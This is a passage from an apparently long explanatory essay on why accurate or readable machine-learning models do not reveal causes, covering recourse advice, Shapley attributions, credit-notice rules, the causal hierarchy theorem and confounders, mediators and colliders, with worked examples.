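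They propose searching over actions instead of entries, using a causal model to predict what else each action would change. They tested this on German credit data with 50 people a model had classed as bad risks. Advice from the older approach took on average 39 percent more effort to follow when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. Under the older advice, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, whereas the new advice was to apply the next year for a loan $800 smaller. These results depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on an assumed causal graph with equations fitted to the data, so the easier advice may not work if the graph is wrong.

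This calculation does not include whether anyone repays the loan. The method uses causal knowledge about the features, but it is still designed to change the prediction, so it could recommend the ten-dollar savings account.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore distinguish acceptance, which is a favorable prediction, from improvement, which is a favorable outcome. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor can take cough drops, which suppress a symptom and change the prediction, or get vaccinated, which lowers the risk of infection. Karimi's method looks for the cheapest action that makes

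P(favorable prediction | this person's features, do(action))

high enough. König and colleagues replace the prediction with the outcome:

P(favorable outcome | this person's features, do(action))

They compared the methods in simulations. In one, a model predicts whether a programmer has senior-level skill. Experience and education cause skill, and skill affects the programmer's activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The table gives the results for applicants who followed the advice after the model rejected them. For the two causal methods, the required probability was 95 percent.

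| Advice from | Became skilled | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Causal recourse (Karimi's approach) | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |

The two methods that aimed at acceptance recommended that everyone polish their GitHub profile. This had a low cost and led to acceptance, but it made none of the applicants better at programming. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, at roughly a hundred times the cost of causal recourse. The researchers chose these costs, and they gave the method the true causal equations, which a real employer would not have. The 98 percent therefore shows how well the method can do with correct causal knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how well it would do with a guessed graph.

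Advice restricted to causes of the outcome can also fail. In another simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse still produced a good outcome for only 43 to 49 percent of people, because it recommended only enough change to move the predicted chance past the model's threshold of 50 percent.

Advice that changes only the prediction may satisfy an applicant who only wants the loan, but it tends to stop working once many people follow it. If every rejected applicant in the savings example opened an account, all 1,000 people would have one and 850 of them would repay. A refitted score would give everyone 85, below the cutoff of 88, so the lender would reject even the people who had always had accounts.

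*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in general. One experiment used college data to predict first-year grades. After the model was refitted on data that included people who had followed the advice, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 percent for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused recourse. The experiment was deliberately designed so that effects of the outcome were easier to change than its causes, so the size of the drop shouldn't be taken as typical. The paper also constructs a case in which even good advice invalidates itself. The model rejects only people with no degree and no GitHub activity, who tend to lack an unrecorded quality, the ability to work independently. When they come back with degrees, a degree becomes a weaker sign of skill, and the refitted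 model may reject them again.

Counterfactual explanations are still useful for contesting a decision. Someone whom a model rejects because of their country of origin may want to challenge the rejection rather than improve their actual outcome. They need to know that the model used their country of origin, and a recommendation to get vaccinated would hide this.

### Dividing a prediction among the features

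Another common kind of explanation gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. One starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's share is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

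The dispute is about how to treat the features that are still hidden. Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant receives an annual interest statement. Everyone with a savings account gets one and nobody else does, but the lender doesn't use the statement to calculate the score. An applicant who has both a savings account and a statement scores 91. The average score is 85, so there are 6 points to divide.

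One option is to fill in the hidden features from applicants who match on the revealed ones. Revealing the statement first then implies that there is an account, so the expected score rises from 85 to 91 and the statement gets all 6 points. If the account is revealed first, it gets all 6. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3 points.

The other option is to fill in the hidden features from all applicants, whether they match or not. Half of them have accounts, so the expected score stays at 85 when the statement is revealed. The account gets 6 points and the statement gets none. (Plotting this kind of average against the values of one feature gives a partial dependence plot.)

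Janzing and colleagues use an example with the same structure and argue for the second option. They argue that the statement deserves no credit because the score would be the same without it. They consider what happens when someone sets one input, which leaves the others unchanged. They also point out that the theory behind SHAP, the popular software for computing these values, required filling in from matching applicants, but the software filled in from all applicants as an approximation because this was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

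*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) replies that the choice depends on the purpose. Filling in from all applicants is "true to the model", because only features the model uses get credit. Filling in from matching applicants is "true to the data", because features that carry the same information share the credit.

They tested both on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced the values of up to ten features, in rank order, with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the rankings that were true to the model. This is expected, because changing an input that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction. They measured only predicted risk, so the test provides no evidence that these changes would have made any borrower more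 likely to repay.

To illustrate the case for attributions that are true to the data, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso. Rankings that were true to the data found more of the 40 genes, because they gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favor of similar ones. A biologist looking for candidates to test in the laboratory would prefer those rankings. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit from attributions that were true to the model by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a related method that spreads weight over similar features. This took seconds instead of six hours.

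Both sides seem to be right about their own question. Attributions that are true to the model identify what causes the prediction. But they require predictions for impossible cases, such as an applicant with a savings account and no statement, and a complicated model's outputs for such cases may be arbitrary. Attributions that are true to the data avoid this problem and can reveal when one feature stands in for another. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of mortality without body mass index, and body mass index still got credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size. An auditor could use the same property to check whether a model indirectly relies on a feature such as race.

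An attribution that is "true to the data" can still credit features that have no causal effect. In the savings example, it gives 3 points to the account and 3 to the statement, though neither affects repayment. The gene experiment had no unmeasured confounder, because the simulated response depended only on measured genes and random noise. With such a confounder, both kinds of attribution could give the top rank to a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

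*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third version, which uses a causal graph of the features. If salary affects savings, then salary gets credit for both its direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through savings. This suits someone who wants to know how a real change in salary would change the prediction, but it still explains only the prediction. The field has not settled on one version, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes its results with both of the older ones.

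### Credit notices

American credit law requires lenders that use scoring models to explain the model's prediction rather than the causes of default. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation, if the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. The lender must name a factor such as the age of a car even if its relationship to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but need not explain how or why it counted against them.

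A notice in the savings example could therefore cite the missing savings account but not the missing interest statement, so an attribution that is true to the data could lead the lender to give an unlawful reason. One of the methods that the official interpretation accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear score, the applicant's points on a factor minus the average points are

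coefficient × (applicant's value − average value)

which is exactly the formula that Chen and colleagues give for Shapley values that are true to the model.

The rule suits its purpose because an applicant can use the notice to spot a mistake in the records or to challenge a factor that the lender should not have used. The law does not require the lender to show that the factor affects repayment or to give financial advice, so an applicant who reads the notice as advice is misreading it.

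### When features affect one another

So far it has been easy to find what causes a prediction because the features were the model's own inputs, but often the feature we care about is not an input. An image classifier takes in pixels, but a doctor wants to know whether it responds to fluid around the lungs. Nobody can add or remove that fluid in an X-ray by editing one input, so even a claim about what causes the prediction needs causal inference.

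Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, give an example of a feature that correlates with a prediction without affecting it. They generated images containing bars, circles and triangles, and built a classifier whose output depended only on the vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles were more common in images with a horizontal bar. They then left horizontal bars out of the list of recorded features, as an analyst who had not thought of them would. Triangles looked important because they correlated with the prediction, although adding or removing one would not have changed it. The horizontal bar was an unmeasured confounder of the triangle and the prediction.

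Their remedy is an algorithm that tests which features remain associated with the prediction when others are held fixed, and keeps only the causal graphs that fit the results. It correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction, and found that triangles and the prediction shared a hidden common cause. Like other methods of this kind, it assumes that effects do not cancel out exactly. The researchers also applied it to a pneumonia classifier, using 240 chest X-rays, and it picked out three findings that doctors associate with pneumonia. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows what caused that classifier's predictions, and a classifier can predict correctly from features other than the ones doctors use.

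A fully readable model does not escape the problem if the question is about what would have happened to a particular person. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, consider models that predict whether people will find a face attractive. Suppose the rule is

predict "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones

and a photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. Would the model still have predicted "attractive" if he had not been smiling? If someone changes only the entry for smiling, the answer is yes. But smiling raises the cheeks, so without the smile his cheekbones might not have looked high.

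Suppose 60 percent of smiling people and 30 percent of unsmiling people appear to have high cheekbones (again, invented numbers). If how a person's cheekbones look with a smile is unrelated to how they look without one, there is a 30 percent chance that this man's would still have looked high had he not smiled. If smiling can only raise the cheeks, everyone whose cheekbones look high without a smile would also have high-looking cheekbones with one, so his chance is 30/60, or 50 percent. Both assumptions fit the same photographs and the same readable rule, and we could not tell which is right by collecting more photographs of this kind.

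Hwang and colleagues prove that an analyst can use observational data to work out what a type of model would have predicted under a different value of W only if the model's inputs are W itself and features that W does not affect. A model that used smiling and gender but not cheekbones would meet this condition. The condition is useful because the analyst only has to know what W affects, not the whole causal graph. But dropping cheekbones may make the model less accurate.

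Karimi's loan example does not meet this condition because the bank uses both salary and savings, and salary affects savings. Karimi and colleagues could still work out what a raise would do because they assumed an equation for savings and that the applicant's other $2,500 would not change. The answer of $225,000 depends on those assumptions, even though the bank's formula is completely transparent.

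### Interventions inside neural networks

Researchers can also record a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. They can overwrite these activations and observe how the output changes. Overwriting them is an intervention, often a very precise one, and it tests claims about the network's computation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain which claims different experiments support, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that they contain information about refusal. This does not show that the model uses that information, because something earlier in the network could affect both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that they affect refusal on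 the prompts tested. This does not show that they are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack. Claiming that a different activation would have stopped one particular harmful answer requires still more evidence, because the claim is about what would have happened in a single case.

Even the modest claims need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than expected. The paper recommends running the same analysis on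 a randomized copy of the network and reporting only the results that exceed those from the copy.

Interventions can mislead in a different way, because a network may have several routes to the same output. If a researcher disables one route, another may take over and leave the output unchanged, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing. Several incompatible explanations of the same behavior can also pass the same tests. Researchers can rule out some of these with more varied interventions, since they have the whole network available and can repeat the experiment at will.

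Experiments on a network's activations cannot show what would happen to patients. Suppose someone had found the activations that represented asthma in one of the 1990s pneumonia networks and set them to zero, and the predicted risk for asthma patients had gone up. This would have been good causal evidence that the network was using asthma to lower its risk predictions, but not that these patients would be safe at home.

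## Why accuracy and readability do not identify a cause

In the haulage, savings-account and pneumonia examples, no one could tell from reading the model what would happen after an intervention. A model with more data, smaller errors or a simpler formula would not fix this, as a small example will show.

### Three worlds with the same records

In an invented example, a company has records of 1,000 office workers. X is 1 for workers who use a standing desk, and Y is 1 for workers who have no back pain.

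| | No back pain (Y = 1) | Back pain (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing desk (X = 1) | 400 | 100 |
| Ordinary desk (X = 0) | 100 | 400 |

X and Y are each 1 for half of the workers. Y is 1 for 80 percent of those with a standing desk and 20 percent of the others. The best model of Y from X takes one line:

predicted chance of no back pain = 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 if standing desk, otherwise 0)

An analyst who predicts the more likely outcome for each worker will be right 80 percent of the time, and no model that uses only X can do better. But at least three different causal structures would produce these records.

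In the first world, the desks prevent back pain. The company hands them out without regard to anyone's health or working conditions, and a worker has an 80 percent chance of being free of pain with a standing desk and a 20 percent chance without one. If everyone had a standing desk, everyone would have the higher chance:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8

In the second world, the building matters and the desk does not. Half of the staff work in a new building (U = 1) and half in an old one (U = 0). Everyone in the new building has a standing desk and nobody in the old one does, so X always equals U. The new building is warm and has good chairs, and 80 percent of its workers are free of pain, compared with 20 percent in the old building. Nobody recorded the building. Standing desks for everyone would leave each worker in the same building as before:

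P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(U = 1) × 0.8 + P(U = 0) × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

In the third world, back pain affects the choice of desk. Half of the workers have no pain, for reasons unrelated to desks. Standing is uncomfortable with a bad back, so 80 percent of the pain-free workers choose a standing desk but only 20 percent of the others do. This gives the same records, because

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

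But giving everyone a standing desk does not change anyone's back:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 0.5

The model is the same in all three worlds, but if the company bought 500 more standing desks, it would relieve the pain of 300 people in the world where desks prevent pain and of nobody in the other two.

More data would not show which of these worlds is the real one, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the right numbers in all of them. No formula could fit the data better, and measures of fit cannot distinguish the worlds because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which are the same in each. Looking for a shorter formula would not help either, because the same formula applies in every world. Preferring the simplest world would rule out the one with the hidden building, but it would not decide between the world in which desks prevent pain and the one in which pain affects the choice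 of desk, because those two have the same number of variables and arrows.

Even a perfect fit can leave the direction of the cause open. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a standard example from the philosophy of science:

height of a flagpole = length of its shadow × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

On level ground, a short formula gives a pole's exact height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. Rearranged, it gives the shadow's length from the pole's height equally well. But sawing off the top of the pole shortens the shadow, while shining a lamp on part of the shadow does not shorten the pole.

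The desk records exclude some answers. If everyone had a standing desk, nothing would change for the 500 people who already use one, 400 of whom are free of pain. The records contain no information about how the other 500 would fare with standing desks, so the total free of pain could be anything from 400 to 900. By the same reasoning, between 100 and 600 people would be free of pain if everyone had an ordinary desk. The effect of standing desks on the proportion of people free of pain is therefore between −0.2 and +0.8, a range that includes both harm and benefit.

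An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how a model's weight can have the opposite sign from the causal effect. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug raises their chance of survival from 70 to 100 percent but lowers everyone else's from 30 percent to zero. Doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have. In the records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of untreated ones. But if every patient took the drug, 25 percent would survive, and if none did, 40 percent would (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30). A model that predicted survival from treatment alone would therefore give the drug a large positive weight, even though the drug lowers survival on average.

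### The causal hierarchy theorem

The desk example illustrates the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result about Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that complete information at one level is almost never enough to answer all the questions at a higher level.

The precise version uses structural causal models. Such a model has observed variables, hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. The functions must not form loops. An intervention replaces one of them with a constant, so the model determines the answers to questions at all three levels.

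The theorem concerns all structural causal models with the same finite set of observed variables. Two of these models agree at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a model M, if every model that agrees with M at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher one. Someone who knew everything about M at the lower level could then work out everything about it at the higher one. The theorem states that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero.

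Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area, so a point chosen at random from the sheet has zero probability of falling exactly on it. "Almost never" has the same meaning here. If someone drew a structural causal model at random, from any smooth distribution, the probability of getting one with a collapse would be zero. (To define the measure, the proof treats models that agree at all three levels as a single point in a space of numbers between 0 and 1.)

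Exceptions with measure zero are still possible, and their measure doesn't tell us how often they occur in nature. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y always copies X, experiments on X and Y settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. But such exceptions occur only when inferring counterfactuals from experiments. There are none when inferring the effects of interventions from observations, because for every structural causal model, another one gives the same observational probabilities but different results for some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states this result separately and describes it as essentially the familiar point that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

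The proof constructs a rival model that fits the same records but has different causal effects. If the observed variables are associated, the rival can have a single hidden variable that affects all of them, with no effects among the observed variables themselves. In the desk example, the hidden building could produce the association between desks and pain even if desks do not prevent pain. If the true model has no effects among the observed variables, the rival can add one that does not show up in the records.

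Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible effect. Each patient's background consists of two fair coin flips. A patient recovers if the first coin is heads, and gets a treatment if the two coins match. Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, so any model fitted to these records will give the treatment a weight of zero. But suppose the treatment would cure anyone whose coins are tails and then heads. These patients never get it, because their coins don't match, so the records stay the same. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent. So neither a zero weight nor a large one establishes whether a treatment has an effect.

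Recording more variables does not necessarily help. Suppose that X affects Z and Z affects Y, and that each variable copies the one before it 90 percent of the time. If Y instead affects Z and Z affects X, with the same rate of copying, the probabilities for the three variables are exactly the same, and X is still unrelated to Y once Z is known. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

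Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference is still possible with assumptions, because the theorem applies only to data without them. If the company knows that nothing affects both desks and back pain, and that pain does not affect the choice of desk, the answer of 0.8 follows from the records. Some algorithms infer parts of a causal graph from observational data, but they also rely on assumptions about how the graph relates to the data.

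### Reliability and faithfulness

The theorem is about data, but people who interpret models usually defend a causal reading by pointing to the quality of the model and its explanation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine this defence. They describe a chain:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

A model is reliable if its predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Researchers can establish both reliability and faithfulness without examining how the phenomenon works, so the two together can't justify a claim about how it works. Oh and Jin argue that this remains true even if both are perfect. Yet scientists often take a faithful explanation of a reliable model as evidence of how the phenomenon works.

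In the first of three cases, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The positive and negative images came from different sources with different markers. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals, so ordinary testing exposed this error.

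In the second case, testing does not expose the error. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table in every hospital where anyone can test the model. A model that relies on posture will then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease. Adding a hospital helps only if posture does not track disease there. A sick patient lying in a healthy patient's posture would show which one the model relies on, but someone has to create that case on purpose or know where to look for it, and this requires knowledge about patients rather than about the model.

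In the third case, the model's output matches the phenomenon for every input. Even then, two models can compute the same outputs in different ways, only one of which resembles how the phenomenon works. A scientist who has that model and believes its explanation will be right only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks.

A doctor can learn whether a drug saves lives from a model that correctly predicts what happens when someone gives patients the drug, even if the model doesn't work the way the body does. Perfect agreement on every input would establish the causal effects, however the model worked, if those inputs included ones that somebody had set from outside. But tests on observational data don't include such inputs. The standing-desk model agrees with the records for every input, yet it is wrong about the intervention in two of the three worlds.

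Oh and Jin write about after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, and a transparent model is better in one respect. The model is its own explanation, so the chain becomes

phenomenon ← model

Transparency does not narrow the gap between the model and the phenomenon. Oh and Jin's argument applies even to a perfectly faithful explanation, which is what a transparent model provides. Transparency is still useful, since a reader who sees "left-right marker" in a formula will probably become suspicious. But that suspicion comes from knowing how hospitals take X-rays, and a reader without that knowledge would have no reason to single out the marker.

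### Objections, and the premises they need

A model that predicts well in many different settings deserves somewhat more trust as a guide to causes. Suppose the analyst applies the desk model to a second company with 1,000 workers, of whom only 20 percent are free of back pain. If pain affects the choice of desk in the same way at both companies, 160 of the 200 pain-free workers will choose standing desks, and so will 160 of the 800 workers with pain. Only half of the standing-desk users will then be free of pain, not the 80 percent the model predicts. If desks prevent pain, the prediction of 80 percent should hold at the second company too. An accurate prediction there would therefore be evidence against the explanation that pain affects the choice of desk.

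If a second company also puts all its standing desks in a comfortable new building, the prediction will hold there too, but that is not evidence against the building being the hidden cause. Accurate predictions in many settings support a causal claim only if the settings differ in ways that would have made the predictions fail under the non-causal explanations. A company that had put standing desks in an old building would be a much better test than a hundred companies that had not.

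Even very capable models can fail to predict the effects of an intervention. Posner and colleagues discuss large models trained on the gene activity of single cells. The models' attention patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others, and the models do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting how a cell responds to perturbation.

A second objection is that readable models suggest good hypotheses. Oh and Jin accept this, but they point out that even a candidate hypothesis needs support from outside the model, such as earlier theory, evidence from similar systems, or a possible test. Without that support, researchers cannot tell a feature that affects the outcome from one that only helps predict it. The desk model gives the company a reason to investigate desks only because posture plausibly affects the back. If the model had given the same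 weight to desk colour, most people would look for another explanation first.

The causal reading is correct if someone assigned the feature at random. If the company had drawn lots for the desks, neither the building nor anyone's back could have affected who got one, and the 0.6 in the model would estimate the effect of the desks. But the table and the formula could look the same with or without the lottery. The causal reading therefore needs an extra premise, that the lottery took place and people used the desks they drew, and the analyst has to learn this from whoever ran it. If the model also included age, the lottery would not justify a causal reading of the weight on age.

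A modeller can also build causal knowledge into the model, as Zapata Gonzalez did with additive models that followed the causal graph of a simulated factory. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the modeller's assumption, not from the model's reliability or faithfulness. Such models may still be worth building, but a causal reading of one depends on that graph being correct.

### A network that predicts orbits

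Astronomy is perhaps the best counterexample. Kepler worked out the shapes of planetary orbits from observations alone, and Newton then found the law of gravitation behind them without being able to move a planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would take a similar step in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On systems it had not seen, the network predicted more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet had not moved.

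The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it the true strength of the force for thousands of systems, as well as for two moments in each system they would test it on. To turn its predictions into something readable, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

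m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search never found this. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of which made the force proportional to

cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

This is short and perfectly readable, but it implies that gravity does not depend on distance. Three of the five formulas left distance out.

As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the earlier failure came from the network's force predictions, not the search.

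The odd formulas summarize the network's predictions about forces after the extra training, not the rule it had used to predict orbits. A short formula may also be a poor summary of bad predictions, so one shouldn't read much into the cosines. The study does show that this network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning the forces that produce them in a usable form, even in simulated data with no unmeasured confounder.

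In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the problem was technical. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels and had to learn which labels were close together in space. The team found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on simpler simulations, using ordinary numerical coordinates and adding noise to the past positions to make the forecasts more stable. They then used R² to measure how well they could recover various physical quantities from each network's activations, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

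| Past positions the network could use | Recovery of the force (R²) | Recovery of the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network appeared to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue along it. With only two, it appeared to compute the force, as Newton did. These tests show what information the activations contain, and the researchers had to know which quantities to look for.

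Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew that, over short time steps, Newton's law predicts the next position from the current one and the one before it. If they had chosen by predictive accuracy, they would have used a longer history, since the networks with longer histories made smaller errors. The difference would matter if a passing star knocked a planet off course. A network that fitted an ellipse to the planet's earlier positions would continue along the old orbit, whereas one that computed the force could follow the new one.

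## Finding out why a feature carries weight

Suppose a software company fits a readable model to predict which customers will renew their subscriptions, and larger discounts lower the predicted chance of renewal. This puzzles the sales team, which offers discounts to keep customers. Before the company drops the discounts, the analyst should list the possible explanations for this result and work out what evidence would distinguish them.

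| Possible explanation | In this example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect | A discount makes the product seem cheap and poor | An experiment that assigns discounts at random |
| Chance | The sample happens to be unusual | New customers |
| Omitted confounder | Staff give discounts to people with little need for the product | How staff decide who gets one |
| Mediator in the model | Discounts increase usage, and the model also includes usage | Which other features a discount could change |
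| Collider | The data cover only people who answered a survey, and both discounts and enthusiasm prompt people to answer | How customers got into the data, and which features have several causes |
| Stand-in | Discounts closely track the type of contract, and the model kept only one of the two | Whether another feature can replace this one |
| Reverse causation | Customers who say they are leaving get an offer | The dates of the offer and the decision |
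| Recording habits | Staff enter a discount only when a customer disputes a bill | Who makes the entries, and when |

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) give a similar list for medical risk factors in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. Several explanations can be true at once. An analyst can also easily invent a plausible explanation for a weight of either sign, so they should look for a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. For example, if customers' need for the product explains the negative discount term, the term should shrink towards zero or turn positive when it is estimated by comparing a month in which every customer got the same offer with a similar month without an offer.

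### Omitted confounders

In a linear regression, one can calculate exactly how much an omitted confounder changes a coefficient. Suppose each unit of discount adds 2 percentage points to the chance of renewal and each unit of need adds 10:

chance of renewal = a + 2 × discount + 10 × need

The company has no record of need. Sales staff give larger discounts to less interested customers, so customers with one more unit of discount have on average 0.5 units less need:

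average need = k − 0.5 × discount

Putting the second equation into the first gives

chance of renewal = (a + 10k) + (2 − 5) × discount

A regression on discounts alone will therefore have a coefficient of −3, although discounts help. The general rule is

fitted coefficient = true effect + (effect of the omitted variable × its slope on the feature)

which here is 2 + 10 × (−0.5) = −3. The difference between the fitted coefficient and the true effect is called omitted-variable bias. The slope of −0.5 only compares customers with one another. It does not mean that a discount reduces anyone's need. If the regression contains other features, both the slope and the effect of the omitted variable are for customers who are alike on those features.

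Even when nobody can measure need, the analyst can often use the rule to work out the direction of the bias from the signs. Need raises renewal and is lower among customers with large discounts, so leaving it out makes discounts look worse than they are. If staff had instead given the large discounts to their keenest customers, discounts would look better than they are.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the rule from linear regressions to nonlinear and machine-learned models. They also give an example of a common cause, U, that produces no bias. U is equally likely to be positive or negative, the feature equals U², and U adds directly to the outcome. U determines the feature completely, but large values of U² come equally often from positive and negative values of U. The slope of U on the feature is therefore zero, and the regression coefficient is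 correct.

If the company later measures need in a survey and adds it to the model, the coefficient on discounts should move from −3 to 2. But a large change in a coefficient does not establish that the added variable was a confounder. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, points out that mediators and colliders also meet the mathematical conditions for omitted-variable bias, even though an analyst who wants a total effect should leave them out.

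### Mediators

Suppose the company also offers training sessions. Each session adds 1 point to the chance of renewal directly and leads the customer to log in two more times a month. Each extra monthly login adds 3 points. If the company assigned the sessions at random, then

total effect of a session = 1 + 2 × 3 = 7

A regression that includes both sessions and logins will have a coefficient of 1 on sessions. This is the direct effect, which is the effect a session would have if the customer's logins somehow stayed the same. If the analyst removes logins from the model, the coefficient rises to 7, which is exactly the change given by the omitted-variable formula. But here the regression that omits logins gives the right number for a manager who is deciding whether to pay for more sessions, because it includes the effect that passes through logins.

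Adding the missing variable corrected the estimate in the discount example, but here it removes most of the effect. The regression output looks much the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know which variable affects which. Dates help, because need existed before the discount and the extra logins came after the session.

### Colliders

Suppose diseases A and B are unrelated, each affects 10 percent of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has either. Among 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only A, 90 have only B and 810 have neither. The hospital admits 190 of the 1,000.

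| | Has disease B | Does not have B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, has A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Admitted, does not have A | 90 | 0 | 100% |

A patient without A must have B, because otherwise the patient would not be in the hospital. The best model of B from these records is

predicted chance of B = 100% − 90 points × (1 if the patient has A, otherwise 0)

This is correct for every group of patients in the hospital, yet A does nothing to prevent B. Admission is a collider, and the hospital held it fixed by keeping records only of people it admitted. The analyst can't see this in the formula, because admission is not one of the features, and so has to ask how people came to be in the data.

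Griffith and colleagues describe how this could happen with COVID-19 tests. In their simplified account of testing in Britain in early 2020, laboratories tested health workers whatever their symptoms, but other people only if they were ill enough for hospital. Health workers would then appear to have milder illness than other people who were tested, even if their jobs exposed them to more virus and made them sicker on average.

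A collider can also be one of the features. In an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and the glucose reading follows the equation

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × (1 if diabetic, otherwise 0) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But it follows from these numbers that the best possible model is a logistic regression with a negative weight on carbohydrates:

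log-odds of diabetes = −43.7 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates

For a glucose reading of 129, the probability of diabetes is about 99 percent if the carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 20, 15 percent if it was 60, and 0.03 percent if it was 100. A large breakfast can explain a high reading without diabetes. The model therefore correctly predicts a lower probability of diabetes when breakfast was larger, but eating more would not protect anyone from the disease.

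Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a suppressor, because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature. A feature may be a suppressor if it has a substantial weight in the model but no association with the outcome on its own. Looking at each feature separately is not a general solution, however, because it leaves all the confounding in place.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, because anyone can read the −0.16 and use it correctly to calculate a prediction. They make a mistake only if they also claim that breakfast prevents diabetes.

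### Stand-ins, reverse causation and recording habits

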